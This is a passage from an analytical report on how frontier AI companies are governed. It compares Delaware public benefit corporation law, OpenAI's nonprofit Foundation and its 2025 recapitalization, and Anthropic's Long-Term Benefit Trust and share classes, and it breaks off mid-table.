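Shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, but the statute provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but a person who owns no shares cannot ask a court to enforce the charter. Someone injured by a model might have a separate, ordinary claim for that injury, with a different remedy. Most of the people who can enforce the purpose are investors, and a successful suit to delay a profitable product might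 lower the value of their own shares. State attorneys general can enforce the promises that OpenAI made to them, but those promises arose from their oversight of its nonprofit, not from public benefit corporation law.

Shareholders who want to enforce the purpose need evidence, and the law entitles them to little. At least every two years, the company must send them a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the relevant facts, and an assessment of how well it did. The company assesses itself against objectives and standards chosen by its board, and it need not publish the statement or let an outsider check it. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) cites these light requirements as one reason Delaware attracts companies that want this corporate form.

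The charter or bylaws can set stricter requirements, such as an annual public statement and certification of the company's progress by an outside body. For a frontier developer, the most useful statement would probably report the results of safety tests and list any planned tests that the company skipped. Shareholders would have learned of the missing eight weeks from such a statement, but only after the launch.

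### Permission to weigh the public good, or a duty to put it first

Suppose a director in the eight-week case accepts all of the reviewers' figures. A delay would cost shareholders $320 million, after counting the losses it avoids, and would spare outsiders $720 million. If the company is a PBC, she may vote either to wait or to launch, because the law lets her decide how much the shareholders' $320 million should count. The statute requires her to balance these interests, but in practice it permits her to favour the public without obliging her to.

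Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, objected that under the company's plans, directors of the new public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter changed the default. It contrasted this with the agreement that then governed OpenAI's business, which put the mission first.

The wording of the purpose therefore matters, as does any rule on how much priority directors must give it. Willison (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's charter that another researcher had obtained from the State of Delaware. In 2021, Anthropic's purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity", and the charter of May 2026 kept that phrase, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal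 structure?* OpenAI's charter of October 2025 commits the company to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by carrying out or funding research.

Anthropic's newer wording gives a director more reason to consider distant dangers, since she can point to the words "long term". But developing AI is also part of the purpose, so a colleague who wants to launch can cite the same sentence. OpenAI's purpose describes a result, which the company could in principle pursue by building less. Both purposes are broad enough to support either side in the eight-week case. One director could argue that the model will help doctors and should reach them sooner, and another that a serious attack would benefit nobody.

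A narrower purpose would be harder to interpret loosely. A charter could commit the company to keeping the risk its models pose to the public below a level set in advance, perhaps by a public panel. Investors would probably resist such a clause because it would sometimes restrict the company, and the directors would still need an honest estimate of the risk. But the clause would give a court a definite standard for judging the company's conduct.

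A charter can also rank the three interests for certain kinds of decision. On safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, as the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) records. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important concession in the restructuring. Other companies could do the same for decisions where they expect the most pressure, such as sales to armed forces or the release of a model's full code.

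### How public benefit corporations have behaved

Existing PBCs provide little evidence of how a PBC acts when its purpose becomes expensive. Few are listed on a stock exchange, and the older ones are all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. The insurer Lemonade builds charitable giving into its product. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, has the stated purpose of improving access to vision products. Neither company has to withhold its product to serve its purpose. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit conflicts with profit.

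Veeva Systems, a software company, went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a PBC in 2021. Its conversion is evidence that shareholders in a profitable listed company will accept the form, perhaps because they did not expect it to cost them much. Etsy, the online marketplace, decided against converting in 2017, partly because of legal uncertainty, according to CNA. The MPower ruling has removed some of that uncertainty.

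Anthropic's listing suggests that investors are not very worried about the legal form, even at a frontier developer. The company warned in its filing that the board might not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favour. Investors still ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to press reports that Freedom Bunker cites, and paid $5 a share more than the top of the range Anthropic had first proposed. They may have admired the purpose or expected enough growth to make up for it. But investors who expected the board to often give up large profits would have had good reason to pay less.

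The scholars Boston 25 News consulted also thought Anthropic had kept wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. With that much leeway, a company could report success whether or not it ever held back a model at great expense.

### Leaving the form

Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. Amendments that took effect on 16 July 2020 cut this to a majority, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) explains. They also removed the right of shareholders who objected to a conversion to be paid the court-appraised value of their shares in cash, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The lower threshold made the form more attractive to companies such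 as Veeva, which could try it knowing they could reverse the decision.

For a company with 100 million shares and one vote per share, the old rule required about 66.7 million votes to drop the status, and the current rule requires just over 50 million. Unvoted shares count against the change, so if only 80 million votes are cast, about 63 percent of those votes must be in favor. The board must first propose the change.

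A founder with most of the votes can organise support for ending a company's public-benefit status more easily than dispersed shareholders, who may find it difficult. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the voting power on certain matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* If a company's founders hold a majority like this on charter amendments, they and the board could end the status without the other shareholders' support.

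xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did give up the status. Fan and Nguyen group it with OpenAI and Anthropic as a startup that wrote public goals into its governance, in its case the advancement of humanity's understanding of the universe. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had ended that status by May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, but in both states the status lasts only as long as the people with enough votes want to keep it.

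Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the form is "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with goals beyond shareholder gains. It is durable only if the company protects the purpose in its charter. The charter can restore the two-thirds vote or set a higher one, and Delaware law then requires the same majority to remove that protection. The charter can also require consent from the holders of a separate class of shares, which the company could issue to a mission guardian.

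Even that would protect only the text, since shareholders could still elect directors who balance the same three interests and decide to launch.

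## Putting a nonprofit in control: OpenAI

A nonprofit, rather than shareholders, appoints OpenAI's directors, and it has controlled the business since it began in 2019. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, who returned within five days. Two years later OpenAI restructured under pressure from two state attorneys general, and critics and defenders still disagree about how much control the nonprofit kept.

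### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership underneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees received a share of future profits but no vote. The nonprofit's board ran the whole enterprise. According to OpenAI's announcement of the design, only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on any decision to pay investors or employees.

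The partnership also limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, whose returns would be capped at $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million.

The cap mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. Its founders thought this could happen if they built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they wanted most of the money to go to the public if it did. The cap also weakened one commercial motive, since an investor who had reached it would gain nothing from further growth.

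The 100-times cap applied only to investors in the first round. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of that round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated these individually. According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits. But in 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the 100-times cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate it would double in about four years. A cap that the company can renegotiate with its investors is weak protection for the public, which takes no part in the negotiation.

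OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. This arrangement shared a weakness with Google's DeepMind agreement, in that the protection began only once somebody declared that AGI had been reached. OpenAI's version was somewhat stronger because the board members who would decide this had no duty to investors.

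### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Sutskever and the three outsiders made up the smallest possible majority.

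On Friday 17 November, these four told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. In a public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

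On Saturday, investors and senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. None of them had a vote. But employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that deal was now in doubt.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Around midnight Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

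On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined as a director.

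The board kept its legal power throughout. No court questioned the dismissal, and even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three of the four remaining directors could have refused to reverse it. But they could not stop the staff from leaving. If most employees had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company while its former staff built the same models for an owner with no duty to the mission. Even a director who cared nothing for profit therefore had a good reason to give in.

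In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described an argument from that week. Managers told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that this could be consistent with the mission. Toner's answer correctly describes a nonprofit director's duty, because the mission was to benefit humanity and the company was only a means to it. But destroying the company would have served the mission only if the technology had disappeared too, and Microsoft's offer ensured that it would not.

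The board made this threat easier to carry out by not preparing Microsoft or the staff, and by never giving employees a reason they could weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. Toner defended the secrecy in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying the directors had expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. She also said that he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo against Altman for the outside directors, but in his deposition he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

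How far the episode tested ethical deliberation is open to dispute. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not a disagreement over product safety or the pace of development, and found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Although the board was not trying to block a dangerous model, the episode shows what happened when directors did something that nearly all the company's investors and staff opposed. A dispute over safety would probably have met the same opposition. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had come to believe companies could not reliably govern themselves against the pull of profit, and they called for government regulation.

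### The recapitalization of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a PBC that ran itself, and the nonprofit would keep some shares and give money to health care, education and science. In May 2025, OpenAI argued that the capped-profit structure had suited a world with one dominant AGI project but did not suit one with many. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that being a nonprofit had made it difficult for OpenAI to raise capital and pay employees in shares.

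The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to block the plan. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The parties settled the details in the restructuring agreements. The recapitalization, which replaced the old profit shares with ordinary stock, closed on 28 October 2025. The campaign group Not For Private Gain compared all three versions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), and the table condenses that comparison.

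| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the whole business | None beyond its votes as a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety and security |
| Mission ranks above profit | Always | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | About 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a warrant |
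| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI removed the profit caps, and in exchange the Foundation received a warrant, a right to more shares. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will get "significant additional equity", but OpenAI has not published the amount.

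Whether this was a good trade for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose that the owners will eventually receive a total of V dollars, and that every investor reaches the cap once the total is C dollars. Suppose also that the Foundation's old stake was a flat 2 percent up to that point. Ignoring the warrant, when V is larger than C the Foundation would have:

old structure = 0.02 × C + (V − C)

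new structure = 0.26 × V

The Foundation would receive the same amount under the old and new structures when V is about 1.32 times C. If C is $1 trillion and OpenAI's owners receive $500 billion, the Foundation gets $130 billion under the new structure, compared with $10 billion under the old one. If they receive $3 trillion, it gets $780 billion instead of $2.02 trillion. The Foundation therefore gained a lot if OpenAI has ordinary success, but gave up most of its claim on the extreme success that the cap was designed for. The value of C is unknown because OpenAI never disclosed its caps in full. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

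The timing is also awkward for OpenAI, because it removed the caps at about the time they might have begun to cost the earliest investors money. Without dilution from later funding rounds, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $3 billion would have reached the 100-times cap at $300 billion. OpenAI was already worth around $500 billion when it removed the caps.

Not For Private Gain raises a further problem with the warrant. Because the warrant rewards the Foundation for a tenfold rise within a fixed period, it gives a body that is supposed to favour caution a reason to prefer speed. The warrant probably has little effect on any single release, but a designer could avoid the problem by giving the guardian a fixed endowment.

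### What the special shares control

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of stock, called Class N, so the Foundation would keep that power even if it sold all its ordinary shares. The California Attorney General recorded the main terms, which give the holder of Class N the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the holder's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, amend its governance guidelines, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors.

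The Foundation has less control over removing directors. The agreement gives it "the power" to remove them, but omits the word "sole". Not For Private Gain points out that, under the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove a director. However, shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

This gives investors less power than it appears to. If two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against removal, about 90 percent of everyone else's shares must vote in favour. Microsoft alone could then block the removal by not voting. The investors also cannot choose the replacement. But a director who knows that investors can remove her without anyone having to give a public reason may become more cautious about annoying them.

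The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, the most important of which is the mission-only rule on safety and security. In the eight-week case, this rule would require a director to ignore the $400 million in lost profit and weigh the $800 million in expected damage only against whatever the public would lose by getting the model eight weeks later. The rule does not cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example. In those decisions, directors balance the usual three interests of a PBC.

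The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the Foundation, and it can require the company to halt a release. Other concessions concern the Foundation's ability to do its job:

- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
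- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on the different duties they owe to each.
- The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, and use it to carry out the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

The last promise does not appear in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain notes that it would have to appear there to bind the company legally.

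The old board had more legal power than the new one because it managed the entire business. But in November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, the CEO, which was the measure most likely to unite staff, investors and Microsoft against it. A power to delay a single model is much easier to use. An eight-week delay would annoy many of the same people, but few of them would change jobs over it. In this respect, the narrower structure of 2025 may protect deliberation better than the broader one it replaced.

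It does not remove the leverage that employees and Microsoft used to defeat the old board. Employees now hold ordinary stock without a cap, and OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, according to Transformer. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, through 2032. An independent panel must now verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, and the declaration no longer ends Microsoft's access. The Foundation can no longer use the Microsoft licence to keep such a system off the market.

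### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

OpenAI said the overlap was meant to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Shared directors do have the advantage of hearing about the company's plans early, whereas a separate board might depend on managers for information, as the directors of 2023 had done. But Kolter's position shows that full overlap is not necessary to get this information. He has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive everything its directors regularly receive, without owing a duty to shareholders.

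The restructuring agreements required a second director of this kind within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI instead added two people to both boards: David Vélez, the head of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of BNY. Vince was previously chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board but not to the company's. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked for the US government on testing frontier models. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and, like Kolter, is a non-voting observer at the company, as the OpenAI Foundation announced.

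Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants a compliant board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

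His arrival brought the Foundation's board to eleven:

| Seat | Directors |
|---|---|
| Both boards | Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince |
| Foundation only | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano |

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, accepts that his appointment "just barely" met the requirement. There is some room for argument because California's version called for "at least one current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone who was already a member in October 2025. Delaware's version simply requires two directors who do not sit on the company's board. The practical difference is small, since nine shared directors out of eleven is about the same proportion as eight out of ten.

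Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If all eleven vote and a simple majority decides, the Foundation needs six votes to remove a director of the company, so at least four people would have to vote against a fellow member of the company's board. In a conflict between the Foundation and the company as a whole, the nine would be on both sides.

### The directors' other interests

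A director can also have a stake in OpenAI's success without owning any of its shares. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several such connections, drawing mainly on documents from Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the restructuring agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been in talks to sell OpenAI electricity. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner that makes AI customer service agents. Altman reportedly took no equity in OpenAI at the recapitalization, but his holdings in about nine companies that do business with it total more than $2 billion.

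The two bank chiefs present a similar problem. Their companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, as Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026. By its count, most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment when the mission and profit conflict.

None of this proves that anyone made a bad decision. Experienced technology executives usually have investments in technology, and a board without them would know less about the industry. D'Angelo, whom the critics name, also voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. The weak point is that the restructuring agreements define an independent director as someone with no relationship that could compromise her judgment, but let the company's board decide who meets that standard. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so if the standard is read narrowly, eight of its nine directors are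 independent. A stricter design would have the two Foundation-only directors, or someone outside, make that decision and publish the reasons.

The 2019 rule stopped directors with a stake in OpenAI from voting on conflicts, but a director could own a large part of one of OpenAI's suppliers and still vote. A rule for a frontier developer needs to cover stakes in suppliers, customers and partners too, because so much of the money passes through them.

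### Whether the nonprofit still has control

OpenAI maintains that nothing essential changed. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" and called the result the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, also took the view that the mission still came first, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The documents support much of this. Investors cannot appoint any directors, and Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

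Critics mostly accept that the powers exist but doubt that anyone will use them. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain, calls this a problem of "intestinal fortitude". Not For Private Gain also argues, in a footnote to its 2025 statement, that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the special shares serve chiefly to protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. Whether the shares protect the mission or entrench management therefore depends on who sits on the Foundation's board.

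Taylor's 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit gives the critics some support. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation was never meant to run a laboratory, but Taylor, who chaired both boards, left out its authority over the company's safety decisions, a power the attorneys general had fought for. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it employed anyone to oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants.

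The Foundation has real control over a few decisions and a strong veto over changes to the structure. Its general power over the company is mostly theoretical as long as nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The simplest fix would be to replace some of these shared directors with people who, like Christiano, serve only on the Foundation's board. If the Foundation's board stayed at eleven, six such directors would form a majority and could act against the company's board without needing votes from any of its members. The agreements don't prevent this, but the current shared directors would have to choose to give up their majority.

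### What a share offering would change

OpenAI may list its shares in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Altman said on the day of the recapitalization that OpenAI would probably need to go public to raise the money for future models.

A listing alone would not end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because new public shareholders would buy ordinary shares and the Foundation would keep its Class N shares, but it would reduce the Foundation's share of the votes. If new shares made up a tenth of the company after the listing, a 26 percent stake would fall to 23.4 percent, and the share of other votes needed to remove a director would drop from about 90 to 87 percent. The Foundation would also lose votes if it sold stock to fund the $25 billion it has committed to health research and to protecting society from AI risks.

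Shareholder lawsuits would also become easier, because plaintiffs would need only $2 million in shares instead of 2 percent of the company. A fund that cares about safety could then sue the directors for neglecting the mission, but a fund that thinks they gave profit too little weight could also sue, at least on matters outside safety and security.

The larger risk is that banks and new investors will ask for simpler terms before the sale. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that Class N and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. The California agreement requires the Foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any charter amendment that materially reduces its rights. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the special shares, and nine of the board's eleven votes belong to people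 who would also be directors of the newly listed company.

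## Letting a trust elect the directors: Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors, but no trustee is a director, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's board largely overlaps with OpenAI's. The trust is weaker than the Foundation in that shareholders elect the rest of Anthropic's board. Since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven founders have held a bare majority of the ordinary shareholder vote. How much the trust's judgment counts therefore depends on what happens when it disagrees with the founders.

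### Five trustees and one share

Anthropic planned something like the trust from its first year. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it had spent the time since then redesigning the committee with the law firm Wilson Sonsini and legal scholars from Yale and Harvard.

Anthropic settled on a purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees must use their powers to see that the company balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They must therefore seek the same balance as the directors of any public benefit corporation, with no duty to put safety first. They differ from those directors mainly in having no financial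 stake.

The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. They own no shares in Anthropic, receive none of its profits and are paid only for their time. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their own successors since then. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic added that the trustees make these choices "in consultation with the company". Outsiders can't easily judge how much weight the company's opinion carries, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement as of early October 2026.

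The trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which pays no dividends and mainly lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. The trustees also advise the board and senior managers on risk, but their advice is not binding.

### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic gave the trust its power in stages. The board had five seats in 2023, and the trust could fill one of them at first, then two, then three. The company argued that a young firm works best with simple governance and that it needed time to correct an experimental design. The drawback was that the trust had the least power while Anthropic was raising its first billions and making promises to investors.

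According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post about charters its author obtained from Delaware in 2024, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By November 2024 the company had raised $13.7 billion. If the board had made its determination by then, the trust could have elected a majority of the directors by July 2025.

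The trust reached a majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now held most of the seats on the board, which had become a seven-member body, but it did not name them. Besides Narasimhan, the company had credited the trust with choosing Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The fourth director needed for a majority might have been Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump, but the notice of his appointment in February had not mentioned the trust. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who pieced this record together in an online discussion, concluded that the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president.

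The trust's majority lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, which left three directors from the trust and three whom shareholders had elected. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October and lists Liddell among the trust's three remaining directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so for more than four months Dario Amodei could decide any question that split the board evenly, even though the trust had the right to fill the seventh seat.

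Even four directors might not have been enough for some decisions. loops notes that earlier versions of the charter required either the investors' own director or 61 percent of the board to approve certain matters, which a private agreement listed. Three directors out of five is 60 percent and four out of seven is 57 percent, so the trust's directors alone would have fallen just short on either board. Anthropic dropped this rule from the charter in the autumn of 2026, but it shows that a majority of seats gives a trust less power when the most important decisions require a higher threshold.

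### Whom the trust has chosen

Nine people have served as trustees. Only Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, remains from the original five.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 | Before 2026 |
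| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | Before 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | Before 2026 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law; former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | Apparently by October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 | |

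Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's arrival and the departures of Bahl and Robinson. Cuéllar's own departure is an inference from UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a Fortune report. The article omits Cuéllar from its list of trustees and reports that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies.

The trust was short of members for most of 2026. Judging by Anthropic's announcements, only three trustees were in office in April, when the trust made the appointment that gave it a board majority. A body this small can act quickly, but losing one or two people can change its character, and some critics think the departures of Matheny and Christiano did.

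Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trustees would include people with expertise in AI safety. Kingston quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies AI companies' policies, as worrying that the two AI safety experts had left and not been replaced, while the trust was putting people from other fields on the board. Kingston himself thought the trustees in mid-2026 covered national security and economic disruption well, but not the danger of losing control of an AI system. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint on his blog, thezvi, after reading Anthropic's listing documents closely. He called the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

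There are partial answers to this. As Kingston acknowledges, Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, and because drug companies must finish a medicine's trials before selling it, his experience is closer to the eight-week case than most executives' is.

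Because the trustees' main job is choosing directors, they also need to judge people well, which an alignment researcher may not do. But they also advise on catastrophic risks, and at least one of them should be able to tell whether a safety test was any good. Christiano could do this, but he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board instead. The trust could answer most of this criticism by filling its vacant seat with someone who has similar experience.

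### What the trust cannot do

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. About two weeks after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove any employee, even once it had its full powers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* reports that this was still true at the listing. The trust also has no authority over particular decisions, so it cannot stop a release or order more tests. Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in everyday business, and said its role was to deal with long-range questions and extreme events.

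In the eight-week case, the trustees might not hear about the dispute in time. Anthropic has to notify them only of steps that could significantly alter the company, and a routine launch may not count. If the trustees did learn of the reviewers' concerns, they could advise the board to wait. They could also threaten to replace any director they had elected who voted to go ahead. This threat would be serious if the trust had replacements ready, but in 2026 it left a seat vacant for more than four months. To make its appointment right matter in a crisis, a trust should keep a list of people who have already agreed to serve.

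Anthropic presented the indirectness of this power as an advantage. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that while OpenAI was in turmoil, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine it happening.

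Hadfield was closer to the truth, at least for a trust with a full majority. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and the trust can replace directors who refuse to. Replacing directors first would take longer, though, and that might help. OpenAI's board surprised its staff and its largest investor, while a trust that had to change the board first would give everyone more warning and would probably have to explain itself. Anthropic's directors also owe duties to shareholders, so unlike OpenAI's nonprofit directors, they would have to weigh the financial damage from a dismissal.

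### The five share classes

Anthropic's listing changed the balance between the trust and everyone else. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83, of which Anthropic issued about 956 million and the seven founders sold the other 24 million, according to Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*. The company divided its stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
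| A | Public investors and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven founders | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
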